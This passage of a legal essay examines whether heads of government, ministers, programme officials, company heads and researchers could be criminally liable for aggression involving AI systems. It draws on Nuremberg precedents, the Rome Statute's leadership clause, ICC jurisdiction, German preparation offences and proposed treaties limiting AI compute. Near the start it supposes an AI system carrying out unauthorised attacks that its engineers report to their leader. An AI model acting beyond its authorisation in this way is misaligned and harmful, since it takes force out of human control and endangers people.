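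Some leaders would avoid asking what the system might do. Funk's bank received gold that the SS had taken from murdered people, and he told the subordinates who handled it not to ask too many questions. The International Military Tribunal concluded that he either knew what the bank was receiving or was deliberately closing his eyes. That finding concerned crimes other than aggression, and Article 30 does not say whether deliberate ignorance can replace knowledge. But an order telling engineers to stop reporting a system's unauthorised attacks would suggest that the leader knew about them.

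### From buying chips to giving the order

An AI programme that ends in an attack might pass through five stages. The government buys chips, trains a general model, adapts it to weapons, writes it into a war plan against a named state and orders the attack. Funk's conviction at Nuremberg suggests that even very ordinary work can count as preparation, before the technology itself becomes dangerous, if it is done for an attack that a leader has already decided on.

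*Buying chips* is the modern equivalent of Schacht's stockpiling. The same processors can run weapons research, weather forecasts and hospital software, so a purchase alone is almost no evidence of a planned attack. If the leader had already chosen a target and bought the chips to have a cyberweapon ready by a certain month, the purchase could be preparation, though a court might find its contribution too small. The best evidence would be a procurement file showing that delivery dates were calculated from the date of an operation.

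Training a general model is even harder to connect with one attack, because its developers may not know what it will be able to do. Prosecutors would want the minutes of the meeting that approved the budget and the list of tests the government requested. A request to test how well the model finds software faults fits almost any purpose, including defence. If officials asked whether it could find faults in one rival's power stations, they had at least begun to think about a target.

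*Adapting the model to weapons* resembles what Dönitz did with submarines, and in most cases it should have the same legal result. But a submarine can sink anyone's ships, whereas malware that disables a nuclear command system has to fit that system, and the developers probably need a replica to test it on. The engineering records can therefore show who the target is before any politician has decided to attack. Defence lawyers would answer that armed forces study their rivals' systems for deterrence or retaliation. That is a good answer unless the records show that the government wanted something useful only for a surprise attack, such as malware that would work only while the rival's forces were at peace.

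Liability could most plausibly begin with a war plan against a named state. Raeder's directives were documents of this kind. The plan must be for an illegal attack, and someone with authority must have adopted it. The International Military Tribunal observed that German staff planning was much like that of every other country's armed forces, although it was then considering whether it could declare the General Staff a criminal organisation. AI makes the existence of a plan even weaker evidence, because an officer could use a model to draft invasion plans for a hundred countries in an afternoon. A prosecutor would have to show that a leader chose one plan and had people act on it, by approving a date, moving forces or giving the system access to the networks it was to attack.

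Planning a war with AI may also leave better evidence of intent than earlier planning did. Hitler's adjutant wrote his account of the Hossbach Conference from memory some days later, and defendants at Nuremberg disputed what Hitler had meant. If officials plan an attack with an AI model, the stored prompts may show exactly what they asked for. A request to find a pretext for the attack, or to estimate how long other governments would take to respond, would be hard to explain as defensive planning, so officials who understand this will presumably delete the logs.

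Giving the order is initiating the attack, so the prosecutor does not need to argue about earlier stages. The remaining question is whether the leader knew the relevant facts.

### Cases 3 and 4

In Case 3, an AI-run operation disables the rival's nuclear command system and power grid, and people die. If the head of government ordered it, he knew the rival had neither attacked nor prepared to attack, so he knew the facts that made the force illegal. It may be harder to prove he knew the facts that made the violation manifest, which Wong expects to be the most difficult part of the mental element. If his engineers told him the power would be off for an hour, but the malware damaged equipment they thought it would spare and the power was off for weeks, he did not know how grave the attack would be. If they had warned him of a long blackout, he would be guilty, so their written forecast would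 be the most important document in the trial.

The programme in Case 3 became preparation when he adopted a plan for this attack and had the system adapted to it. Any later work for that plan was also preparation, even routine work on data centres. A predecessor who had only funded the underlying model would not be guilty. If the predecessor had commissioned the malware for the rival's grid but intended it for retaliation, he would probably also be acquitted, although the court would examine his reasons closely.

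In Case 4 the state invades with conventional forces, and its commanders use a general-purpose AI system to plan and run the invasion. The head of government is guilty if he ordered it. The programme was not preparation when it began, because the engineers built the system for many uses and there was no invasion to prepare. The commanders began using it to plan an act of aggression when they asked it how to carry out this invasion, whatever they had used it for earlier. A court might also doubt that the system was essential, since armies invaded neighbouring states for centuries without AI.

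Documents could reverse that result. If they showed that the head of government had chosen the target before the programme started, and had approved the money because his generals told him they could not manage the invasion's logistics without AI, his position would resemble Funk's. The programme's civilian uses would not help him, because a leader can use the same computer to prepare an attack and improve the health service.

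### Real operations that reportedly involved AI

Case 4 is close to what armed forces already do. In January 2026 American forces attacked targets in Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation. Anthropic declined to say whether this was true, and the model's role is unclear from public accounts. Newspapers also reported that American forces used AI tools to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the war against Iran that began at the end of February.

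Many international lawyers considered the Venezuelan raid a clear violation of the Charter, and some called it aggression. The American government described it as a law-enforcement operation with military support. Lawyers were similarly critical of the attack on Iran, which Washington defended as necessary for its security. These arguments were about whether the United States had a right to use force, and the answer would be the same if its officers had planned both operations without AI.

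The reports also would not make buying the models preparation for either operation. The Pentagon buys commercial models for many kinds of work, and there is no public evidence that anyone bought Claude in order to capture Maduro. A court examining these operations would look at the officials who approved the plans. Hegseth wants new commercial models in military use so quickly that American forces may soon use one in planning almost every operation, lawful or not. A prosecutor could then infer very little from a government's acquisition of such a model.

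## Who could be charged and tried

Hundreds of people might help prepare an AI-enabled attack, from the head of government to the engineers who test the software. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor could charge with aggression only the few who were able to control or direct what the state did. The International Criminal Court would usually lack jurisdiction even over them, because the states with the strongest AI programmes have not joined the treaty or have not accepted its rules on aggression.

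### The leadership clause

The leadership clause applies to people "in a position effectively" to control or direct the state's political or military action. According to Wong, "in a position" suggests an official post with powers attached, while "effectively" suggests that the person must be able to use those powers in practice. A ceremonial president who signs whatever the cabinet sends him would not qualify. A footnote to the Elements of Crimes allows for more than one person in such a position.

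Volker Nerlich, then a legal adviser at the Court, argues in Harvard International Law Journal's *Spring 2017 Symposium* (2017) that control does not have to be complete. If it did, only dictators could commit the crime, and arguably none of the Nuremberg defendants had that much control over Germany's wars. He also points out that the clause concerns control over the state's political or military action, not over the particular attack. A foreign minister with a real say in war and peace could therefore fall within it even if she had only a small part in the attack, but a culture minister would not, however powerful he was in his own field.

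For other crimes, Article 25 of the Statute covers people who order, encourage or assist the crime as well as those who commit it. An early draft would have excluded aggression from these rules. The drafters later kept the rules but added Article 25(3 bis), which applies them to aggression "only to persons in a position effectively to exercise control" over the state's action or to direct it. An arms dealer who knowingly supplies weapons for a massacre can therefore be guilty of assisting a war crime, but one who knowingly supplies them for an invasion is not guilty of assisting aggression unless he also holds such a position.

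An ally's minister would normally escape liability too. If he lends another government the AI system it needs for an attack, he controls his own state's action, but the Elements require control over the state that committed the act of aggression. He could be liable only if his own state's help was itself such an act, for example if it let the attacker use its territory.

### Whether the clause narrowed the post-war law

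The clause is stricter than the test American judges used in 1948 to try senior German officers in the High Command case. Just Security's *The Leadership Clause in the Crime of Aggression* quotes that test. To be guilty, an officer had to know of a planned war, be in a position to "shape or influence" the policy of starting or continuing it, and use that position to further the policy. He was not guilty if he hindered the policy as far as he could. The judges acquitted all the officers of crimes against peace because none of them had made policy.

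Even this test may have been narrower than the law the judges were applying. Opinio Juris' *Is Aggression a Leadership Crime?* (2024) argues that neither the Nuremberg charter nor the main Nuremberg judgment limited the crime to leaders. Control Council Law No. 10, the Allied law behind the later trials, did not either, although some of the American judges read such a limit into it.

Kevin Jon Heller calls the move to "control or direct" a "significant retreat" from Nuremberg. He thinks the drafters mistakenly believed that the post-war tribunals had used this stricter test. Carrie McDougall replies that they knew the older test was broader and chose to narrow it. The records Wong cites mostly support McDougall, because a 2007 report mentions the "shape or influence" precedent. Some delegates worried that in a democracy a very large number of people could be said to shape or influence policy.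 But the drafters were also reluctant to reopen a phrase that most governments already liked.

It is less clear that the change excludes business leaders. A 2009 report records the view that the clause was broad enough to cover people with effective control who were not formally in government, "such as industrialists". McDougall would exclude business and religious leaders unless they also lead the state in practice, as Ayatollah Khomeini did in Iran. The two positions are close, since both depend on effective control. A company head who could direct the government would be covered, but very few can.

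### Why the post-war courts acquitted industrialists

Two of the American trials of industrialists at Nuremberg included charges of crimes against peace, and the judges acquitted every defendant on those charges. The longer judgment concerned IG Farben, the chemical company that helped make Germany less dependent on imported fuel and rubber. According to the United Nations' *Historical Review of Developments relating to Aggression* (2003), prosecutors charged 24 of its officials, 23 of whom stood trial. The prosecutors argued that rearmament was so large and so fast that the officials must have known it was for aggressive war.

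The judges rejected this, trying to avoid hindsight and consider how things had looked to the defendants at the time. Hitler had talked of peace in public and disclosed his plans only at secret meetings. Military experts who knew the scale of rearmament might have inferred those plans, but the defendants were industrialists, mostly from the chemical trade. There was no proof that they knew how far rearmament had gone or how strong Germany's neighbours were. Knowledge of the neighbours' strength mattered because whether a country has more weapons than it needs for defence depends on what its rivals have.

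The judges also thought the defendants had followed the country's leaders rather than led the country. If supplying a war were enough to convict, they could see no way to exclude the farmer who grew more food for the army or the housewife who saved fat for munitions. They compared the defendants with Albert Speer, who took over German arms production in 1942. The main Nuremberg tribunal had acquitted him of crimes against peace because the wars had already begun and his factories helped the war effort in the same way as other industries.

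Paul Hebert, one of the IG Farben judges, concurred in the acquittals with evident reluctance. He wrote in his opinion, archived online at Mazal Library, that other judges might as easily have convicted on the same evidence. The main tribunal's caution about inferring that a defendant knew of the plans persuaded him.

In the Krupp trial, the judges acquitted twelve officials of the steel and arms company on these charges before the defence had presented its case. The prosecution had described a "Krupp conspiracy" to prepare for war, but the Nuernberg Military Tribunal (1948) found no conspiracy separate from the Nazi one. It held that the prosecution had to connect the defendants with the specific invasions in the indictment and had not done so. However, the judges expressly refused to say that industrialists could never be guilty of such charges.

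In *Special Concurring Opinion of Judge Wilkins*, Wilkins (1948) came close to convicting some of the Krupp defendants. He thought the evidence against several was "well nigh compelling", but the Nuernberg Military Tribunal record shows that he gave them the benefit of "a very slight doubt". Gustav Krupp had run the company until 1943, after all the wars had started, and his authority had overridden theirs. Allied prosecutors had charged him in the main Nuremberg trial, but he was never tried because he was too ill.

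A French court convicted one industrialist, the steel magnate Hermann Röchling, of waging aggressive war, but an appeal court overturned that part of the verdict in 1949. No industrialist's conviction for aggression survived, even though the courts used a looser test than Article 8 bis does. The change that Heller criticises may therefore matter less for company heads than he suggests, because the post-war judges were already unwilling to treat suppliers as leaders.

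Some of the reasoning in IG Farben would protect the head of an AI company less than it protected chemical manufacturers. He can compare his models with his rivals' on public tests, and he has heard officials say that they want dominance. His company may employ former intelligence officers who can explain what a system is for. But if he knows only that his government wants to be far ahead, he does not know that it plans to attack anyone.

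### Five people in an AI programme

The *head of government* falls within the clause in all four cases, assuming that he actually governs. A prosecutor would find it much harder to prove the act of aggression, or that he knew the relevant facts, than to prove his position.

A *defence minister* normally falls within it as well, because the minister directs what the armed forces do. In some countries the prime minister or a small security council takes the decisions and the defence minister mainly runs the budget, so the prosecutor would have to show how the government worked in practice. Nerlich thinks that a minister who controls policy on war and peace but is only indirectly involved in the attack might be an accomplice rather than a principal. The Court could convict the minister in either role if it had jurisdiction.

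The *official who runs the AI programme* is the hardest case. He may spend more money than most ministers and know far more about what the system can do, but the clause requires control over the state, not over its most important technology. If he builds what others order and has no say in when the state uses force, the clause probably does not cover him.

Speer's acquittal would help such an official only in part, since Speer took office after the wars had begun. Paul Körner was Göring's deputy in the Four Year Plan, the programme that prepared the German economy for war. In another American trial, the judges convicted him for his part in preparing the attack on the Soviet Union. A deputy in Körner's position today would argue that he shaped policy but did not control it. The argument might succeed unless he attended the meetings where the leaders decided on the attack and his opinion carried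 real weight.

The *head of a company under state contract* would usually fall outside the clause. He can refuse to renew the contract or withdraw a model, and the government may find it hard to replace him. But being able to refuse help is different from being able to direct the state. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, his satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. His refusal greatly affected that operation, but few would say that he directed Ukraine's military action.

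Some lawyers would set the limit lower and include anyone whose contribution to the decision to use force was indispensable. This might cover a company head who persuaded a hesitant president that an attack would succeed. It should not cover one who only supplied the system, even if the system was essential, because providing the means for a policy is not the same as forming it. The lower limit also fits the words "in a position" badly, because they suggest something more lasting than the influence of an adviser whose opinion was decisive once.

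A *senior researcher* falls outside the clause even if she designed the system and knew what the government meant to do with it. She could still be guilty of other crimes, because Article 25(3 bis) restricts liability only for aggression. If she knowingly helped to build a system for killing civilians, for instance, a prosecutor could charge her with assisting a war crime.

AI might make these distinctions harder to apply. If a government let an AI system choose when and where to strike, and ministers mostly accepted its choices, whoever wrote the system's instructions could have more effect on the state's military action than the defence minister. If that person were a company engineer, a prosecutor could argue that "effectively" refers to real power and that a modest job title is no defence. Wong's reading of "in a position" would exclude the engineer, since it requires a formal leadership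 post. Handing over the decision would not protect the ministers, because they could take it back.

### Accomplices outside government

Juan Calderon-Meza, also writing in the Harvard International Law Journal symposium, thinks the Court could still try private accomplices. He argues that the leadership clause should limit only the principals, that Article 25(3 bis) does not specify whether accomplices must be state officials, and that silence in the Statute does not always amount to a prohibition. He was thinking mainly of private military companies. On his view, a private person's significant contribution to the attack would be enough, and a company that supplied the AI system for an invasion could easily have made one.

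The text seems to be against him. Article 25(3 bis) does not mention state officials, but it limits every form of participation in Article 25 to people in a position to control or direct the state's action. An accomplice can therefore be a private citizen, but only one who has that control. The procedural decisions he relies on also concerned matters the Statute had left open, such as how lawyers may prepare witnesses, whereas judges must construe the definition of a crime strictly.

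Nerlich reaches a more limited result. He accepts that accomplices must satisfy the clause, but thinks there can still be accomplices, because more people may control a state's policy than decided to attack. His reading gives Article 25(3 bis) some effect and seems the better one, but it does not extend the crime to suppliers.

In the same symposium, MacKennan Graziano and Lan Mei, then students at Harvard, accepted that the clause seems to cover accomplices and wanted states to change it so that anyone who fuels a conflict could be liable. That change would make AI companies more careful about whom they supply. But it would bring back the problem that troubled the IG Farben judges, since cloud providers and chip makers contribute to almost everything a modern army does.

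Calderon-Meza hoped that private accomplices could be tried when the head of a powerful non-member state was immune. Immunity is now a smaller obstacle than it seemed in 2017, because the Court's Appeals Chamber held in 2019 that heads of state have no immunity before international courts. But without a Security Council referral, the Court can try aggression only if a member state committed the act, so it could not try even a British or German contractor who helped a non-member attack.

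### Whose leaders the Court can try

For genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, the Court has jurisdiction if the crime took place on a member state's territory or the accused is a national of a member state. It therefore has jurisdiction over an American officer who commits a war crime in Germany. The rules for aggression are much narrower. The Kampala amendments, reproduced in the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2025), set out two routes to a trial.

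One limit on the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction is Article 15 bis, which applies to cases that the Security Council has not referred. Under paragraph 5, the Court may not try aggression committed by nationals of a non-member state or on its territory. This also leaves non-members unprotected. If Germany attacked a data centre in the United States, the Court could not try the German chancellor for aggression, even though Germany has ratified the amendments.

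A member state can opt out under paragraph 4 by lodging a declaration, as Kenya did in 2015. The declaration must come before the attack, but the paragraph sets no minimum notice period. A government planning an attack could therefore opt out first, although doing so would probably make its neighbours suspicious.

States also disagreed about members that had neither ratified the amendments nor opted out. Some thought the Court could try these members' leaders if the victim state had ratified. When the Assembly activated the Court's jurisdiction in 2017, it took the opposite view at the insistence of several governments, including France and the United Kingdom. Its resolution excludes aggression committed by nationals of a member that has not ratified, or on that member's territory. It also reaffirmed the judges' independence, so a few lawyers think the judges could still disagree, but the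 Court would take a large risk by convicting a leader in defiance of the resolution.

The other route is a Security Council referral under Article 15 ter. This article has no exclusion for non-members and no opt-out, so the Council could refer an attack by any state, but each of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France) can veto the referral. The Council has referred only two situations of any kind, Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria.

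### The states with leading AI programmes

The *United States* signed the Rome Statute in 2000 but announced in 2002 that it would not join. If it carried out the operation in Case 3, the Court could not try the president for aggression unless the Council referred the attack, and the United States would veto a referral. The Court could still examine war crimes if the operation killed civilians in a member state, though the United States also rejects the Court's jurisdiction over such crimes. Under a 2002 law the president may use all necessary means to free Americans whom the Court detains, and in 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Court officials.

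*China* voted against the Statute in 1998 and has never signed it, so the legal result is the same. If either country attacked the other with AI, the Court could not try either country's leaders for aggression. The Court therefore has almost no jurisdiction over this crime in the race that Hendrycks and colleagues worry about most.

The *United Kingdom* and *France* are members, and the Court can try their nationals for the other three crimes. Neither had ratified the Kampala amendments when the Assembly reviewed them in July 2025. Under the 2017 resolution, the Court cannot prosecute their leaders for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case, and both countries can veto a referral. This gives them almost the same protection as the United States without leaving the Court. However, a leader who attacked them could not be tried for aggression either.

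The Court could try any of the four cases on its own initiative only if the attacker and the victim were both members that had ratified the amendments and the attacker had not opted out. An AI-run attack by Germany on Spain would qualify, but such a war is very unlikely.

### Preparation before the Court had jurisdiction

The Court can't try crimes of aggression committed before 17 July 2018, when its jurisdiction over them began. This date will seldom matter for frontier AI, since most of the relevant programmes are more recent. The amendments take effect for each state one year after it ratifies them, and that date matters more because a government may ratify in the middle of a long programme.

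Suppose a head of government approves a plan in 2027 and then leaves office. His successor ratifies the amendments in 2029, they take effect in 2030, and she carries out the plan in 2031. She can be tried if the victim state has also ratified them. The first leader would argue that everything he did came before the law applied to his state.

The prosecutor could answer that the crime was complete only when the attack took place in 2031. But under Article 24 of the Statute, nobody is responsible for "conduct" before the Statute entered into force, which suggests that judges should look at what the accused did and when. The tribunal for Rwanda faced a similar problem because it could try only crimes committed in 1994. Its appeal judges held in 2007 that all the elements of a crime, including the accused's own acts, had to fall within that year. If the Court followed this approach, it would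 acquit the first leader.

Earlier evidence would still be useful. The Rwandan tribunal let prosecutors use older material to show the background or a defendant's intentions, and the successor's trial could likewise include a 2027 planning document that she inherited. If the first leader stayed on as an adviser and helped revise the plan in 2030, the prosecutor could charge him for that work, provided he still had enough power to satisfy the leadership clause.

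### Attempts to close the gap

When states adopted the amendments in 2010, they agreed to review them seven years after the Court's jurisdiction began. Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu formally proposed a change in April 2025. Their proposal would let the Court try aggression if either the state where the conduct occurred or the accused's state of nationality had accepted the amendments. It would abolish the opt-out and the exclusion of non-members but keep the definition of the crime.

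Under this proposal, if the United States or China disabled Germany's power grid and people died, the Court could try the leader responsible without a Security Council referral. Judges would probably reject the objection that he gave his orders in his own capital, because the attack happened in Germany and the Court held in 2018 that it could act on a cross-border crime if part of it took place in a member state.

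More than 35 states supported the proponents as a "Group of Friends". Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom submitted a rival draft resolution days before the special session, which met in New York from 7 to 9 July 2025. The five states wanted more time to reach consensus and did not ask others to reject the change outright. Their draft would have held a conference on the proposal only once a larger share of members, provisionally two-thirds (84 of 125), had ratified the existing amendments. Governments had taken 15 years to reach 49 ratifications, so at the same pace the conference would have been about a decade away.

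Some of the objections were substantial. Several states thought the opt-out was part of a hard-won bargain, and that binding governments to rules they had never accepted could infringe their sovereignty. The Court must also find that a state committed aggression before it can convict that state's leader, and the international lawyers Dapo Akande and Antonios Tzanakopoulos question whether it can make that finding about a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. Supporters answered that victims of aggression deserve the same access to justice as victims of war crimes. It is also relevant that two of the five sponsors of delay, France and the United Kingdom, have permanent seats on the Security Council and frequently use force abroad.

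The Assembly did not adopt the amendment. ASIL reports that on 9 July the Assembly agreed by consensus to set up a subgroup to study the subject, hold a meeting in 2027 and reconsider the proposal at a special session in 2029. The resolution put ratifications at 49 out of 125 and noted that the Court had never opened an investigation into aggression. The narrow rules will therefore remain until at least 2029. Even if states adopt the change that year, under its supporters' draft it would take effect for each state only a year after that state ratified it, and some governments think it would need ratification by seven-eighths of all members.

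Because the International Criminal Court (ICC) cannot try Russia's leaders for aggression against Ukraine, Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, agreed in June 2025 to create a special tribunal. Its statute uses a definition based on Article 8 bis, so its judges may be the first since the 1940s to decide how far down a government liability for the crime extends. Its creation would also show that willing states can set up a court without the Security Council, though a sitting president, prime minister or foreign minister would keep immunity until leaving office. The tribunal will give much less guidance on AI programmes. Russia invaded with a large conventional army, so the judges will not have to decide whether a cyber operation is armed force or when research on a general-purpose technology becomes preparation for an attack. The tribunal's jurisdiction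 covers only aggression against Ukraine, and the ICC need not follow its rulings.

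## Laws that punish preparation even without an attack

On the usual reading, the Rome Statute makes the crime of aggression depend on an attack. German law, by contrast, can punish a leader for planning an attack that never takes place, if the planning put Germany in danger. In 1954 the International Law Commission proposed separate offences of threatening aggression, preparing to use force and breaking arms-limitation treaties. The head of government in Case 1, who sought dominance but never used force, would probably go free even under these rules, because he had no plan to attack anyone. A treaty limiting AI development, backed by criminal penalties, could change that, but no such treaty is in force.

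### Germany's danger clause

Article 26 of the German constitution forbids acts that prepare a war of aggression and requires parliament to make them crimes. West Germany did so in 1968 (Hartig 2018, *Die mäßig pazifistische Neuregelung des Aggressionsverbrechens nach § 13 VStGB*). The offence, since replaced, covered anyone who prepared a war of aggression in which West Germany was to take part and thereby created a danger of war for the country (quoted in full in Kirsch 2015, *Das Verbrechen der „Aggression“*). It did not cover waging the war.

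The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Völkerstrafgesetzbuches* (2016) replaced this offence with section 13 of the Code of Crimes against International Law, which took effect in January 2017. Section 13 takes the manifest violation threshold and the leadership clause from Article 8 bis. Carrying out an act of aggression is punishable by life imprisonment. Planning, preparing or initiating one is punishable by life or at least ten years (at least five in less serious cases), but only if the attack takes place or the leader's conduct creates the danger of an act of aggression "for the Federal Republic of Germany".

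In *Gutachterliche Stellungnahme*, an expert opinion for a parliamentary committee, Kress (2016) explained that the danger clause goes beyond customary international law, which requires an attack, but that Germany was free to go further in its own criminal law. He complained that the government's only justification for the clause was that the old offence had contained it.

A prosecutor relying on the clause must prove that the leader planned or prepared an act of aggression and that this created the danger. The notes to the German federal government's draft of the law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Völkerstrafgesetzbuches* (2016), explain these terms. Merely thinking about a war is not planning, but drawing up a war plan can be, even if the plan is still unspecific. Preparation means recognisable steps that further the attack, such as mobilising troops or "concrete" armament measures.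 The notes treat the danger as an objective condition, so under general principles of German criminal law the leader need not have intended it. They also contain an answer to the harm principle. Leaders normally plan a war as a group, and the government thought that such planning already endangered world peace because it can gather a momentum that nobody controls.

The words "for the Federal Republic of Germany" are unclear. Kress asked parliament to specify whether they cover attacks by Germany, attacks on Germany or both, but parliament passed the clause unchanged.

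Suppose Germany is the state in Case 1. Its chancellor has built the strongest AI in the world and declared that Germany seeks dominance, and a frightened rival moves its missiles within range. The danger is real, but the chancellor has not committed the offence, because he has not planned or prepared an act of aggression. The danger clause allows a prosecutor to prove danger instead of an attack, but the prosecutor must still prove planning or preparation.

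The result could change if investigators found a signed but unexecuted directive to destroy the rival's missile silos. The chancellor would then have planned an act of aggression, and the case would depend on the danger this created. If he was close to giving the order, there was a danger of an attack by Germany, but if nobody outside his office knew of the directive, there was hardly any danger of an attack on Germany. If the rival discovered it and got ready to strike first, Germany was in danger of war, but that strike might have been lawful self-defence. Section 13 requires a danger of aggression, whereas the old offence required only a danger of war.

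If the clause protects only Germany, it also fits the pursuit of decisive military advantage badly. A larger German lead would make its rival less likely to attack, so successful preparation would endanger other countries but not Germany, whereas the clause would apply more readily to a chancellor preparing a war that Germany might lose.

Germany could also be the rival. Section 13 applies to foreigners acting abroad only if the act is directed against Germany, so a foreign president who planned to disable the German power grid could be guilty. German courts could not try him while he was in office, because sitting heads of state and government have immunity. Kress wanted the law to separate its international part from its purely German part, partly because special immunity rules apply to international crimes. A former president might therefore still claim immunity against a charge based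 on the danger clause alone. Hartig criticises the new law because German prosecutors could do nothing if the United States prepared to attack China, unless Germans were involved.

According to the German government, no court had convicted anyone of the old offence by 2016. Federal prosecutors had received complaints about Patriot missiles in Turkey, anti-piracy patrols off Somalia, the delivery of a submarine to Israel and the wars in Kosovo, Iraq and Libya, but they opened no investigation into any of these.

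### Other national codes

Austria's code punishes preparation without requiring danger. Under section 321k, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 321k StGB Verbrechen der Aggression*, a leader who plans or prepares an act of aggression faces five to ten years in prison, and one who initiates or executes it faces ten to twenty. The section does not expressly require the attack to take place, but it describes the act in the words of Article 8 bis, so a defence lawyer could again argue that an attack that never happened has no gravity or scale. Because planning has a separate penalty, it seems to be an offence in its own right, though that penalty might be meant only for planners who left office before the attack.

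Poland's criminal code makes it an offence to prepare for a war of aggression, and Article 353 of Russia's code covers planning and preparing one. Neither provision expressly requires that the war begin. Article 353 did not stop the Russian government, which controls the country's prosecutors, from invading Ukraine.

Ukraine's criminal code also covers planning and preparation, but its courts have applied it to a war already under way. In 2019 a Kyiv court convicted the former president Viktor Yanukovych, in his absence, of treason and complicity in waging aggressive war. No country appears to have convicted anyone in recent decades for preparing a war that never started.

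### The Nuremberg Charter and the 1954 draft code

East Germany also made it a crime to plan or prepare a war of aggression. *Strafrecht DDR Lehrkommentar StGB* (1970), a legal commentary, presents this as a direct consequence of the Nuremberg trial. The Nuremberg Charter was broader than Article 8 bis because it also covered taking part in a "common plan or conspiracy" to wage aggressive war, and wars "in violation of international treaties, agreements or assurances".

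Conspiracy is a crime of agreement, so in principle it requires no attack. The Nuremberg judges convicted eight defendants of it but interpreted it narrowly, requiring a clear criminal purpose and a plan not too far removed in time from decision and action. The Nazi party programme of 1920 and the political statements in *Mein Kampf* were not enough. By that test, a national strategy that promises AI dominance is not a conspiracy to wage war. The Rome Statute has no general crime of conspiracy. Its closest rule, on contributing to a crime by a group, applies only if the group commits or attempts the crime.

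The Nuremberg judges never had to decide what the words on treaties added. They found that Germany had waged aggressive wars against twelve nations, so they thought it unnecessary to examine at length which treaties those wars had broken. At the Krupp trial in 1948, a prosecutor argued that preparing a war in breach of treaties was a crime even without other proof of aggression. According to Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume IX*, one judge replied that the court might want to hear more about that. The prosecutor also argued that Germany could only have been breaking the Treaty of Versailles to prepare for a war, but he conceded that the war might have been defensive. Article 8 bis omits the treaty rule, which in any case concerned wars that broke a treaty. A government can break an arms treaty without planning any war.

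The International Law Commission's 1954 draft code came closer to covering such conduct. Its offences included threatening aggression, preparing to use armed force "for any purpose other than national or collective self-defence", and breaking treaties that protect peace by limiting armaments, none of which required an attack. The head of government in Case 2 would have been guilty under the rule on threats.

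The code never became law. The International Law Commission's *Draft code of crimes against the peace and security of mankind* (2015), an official history, shows that the General Assembly postponed it in 1954 and 1957 because governments had not yet defined aggression, and declined to take it up in 1968. Governments agreed on a definition in 1974, and in 1981 the Assembly asked the Commission to resume work on the code.

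Doudou Thiam, who led that work as special rapporteur, wanted to drop preparation. In *Third Report on the Draft Code of Offences* (Thiam, 1985), he argued that if no attack followed, it was unclear what the consequences should be, and if one did, the aggression was already a crime. The first half of this argument is weak, because the consequence could be a trial, as in Germany. His stronger objection was that nobody could say when preparation begins or what counts as evidence of it. *Fourth report on the draft Code of Offences* (Thiam, 1986) still included threats and breaches of treaties on peace and weapons. The treaty offence was gone by 1991, and the International Law Commission's *Draft Code of Crimes against the Peace and Security of Mankind* (1996) contained no separate offence of preparation, threat or treaty breach.

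### What could mark preparation as criminal

Thiam's difficulty is practical, because a missile or cyberweapon looks much the same whether its owner wants to attack or deter. A law that punishes preparation before an attack therefore needs some outward sign that distinguishes preparation for aggression from lawful defence, such as a concrete danger, a plan against a named state or the breach of an agreed limit.

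If danger alone were enough for guilt, the head of government in Case 1 would become guilty as soon as his rival was frightened enough to consider bombing his data centres. A hostile government could then make him a criminal by threatening him. German law avoids this by also requiring planning or preparation, so the danger requirement mainly excludes plans that never came near to causing a war.

A plan against a named state is better evidence of aggression. It resembles the directives that helped to convict Raeder, and requiring one would leave the head of government in Case 1 innocent, since he has no such plan. But the plan may appear very late. A government that wants a decisive advantage can build the system first and choose a target afterwards, and with AI its officers might need only days to write the plan. The attack could be hours away by the time there was anything to prosecute.

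If the state in Case 1 had promised not to train models above a certain size, and its head of government approved a larger one, he could be guilty as soon as the training went over the limit. The prosecutor would not have to prove that he had a target or intended to attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it requires its members to punish people who make chemical weapons, whether or not anyone uses them. The International Court of Justice's ruling on armaments in Nicaragua's case would not prevent such a prosecution, because the state would have accepted a limit.

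But breaking a limit on AI is not evidence of planned aggression. A leader would be guilty of the offence if his government trained a model above the limit to find cancer drugs, but not if it planned an invasion with a permitted one. It would be more accurate to call the offence a breach of a safety rule than preparation for an attack.

### A treaty limiting AI

The most detailed proposal for such a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence. They are mainly concerned that humans could lose control of such a system, but they also mention that AI could undermine deterrence and start wars.

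The limit is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and training with less would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed maximum. The state in Case 1 has the strongest AI in the world, so it would almost certainly have exceeded the limit.

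A violation would also be easier to prove than a war plan, because the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners used them. Inspectors would not have to prove what a leader intended, though they would have to find any secret data centres.

The computation limit is less reliable as a measure of danger. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that better algorithms let developers get more from the same amount of computation. Governments would therefore have to revise the limit, and a criminal court would need to know which version applied when the training took place. A leader could also withdraw his country from the agreement before starting, though this would at least warn other governments. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three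 years later.

Existing proposals would mostly penalise people other than the leaders who order the research. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on which Scher and colleagues draw, contains a similar draft treaty. Article IX of the draft would require each country to set up an agency to penalise researchers and organisations that do forbidden research. In Case 1 that agency would belong to the government that had ordered the research. A note to the draft suggests that parties might extend crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". Crimes against humanity have no leadership clause, and the Court has wider jurisdiction over them than over aggression, so in principle the extended crime could apply to a president as well as his engineers. But states would have to amend the current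 definition, because it requires an attack on a civilian population and training a model is not such an attack.

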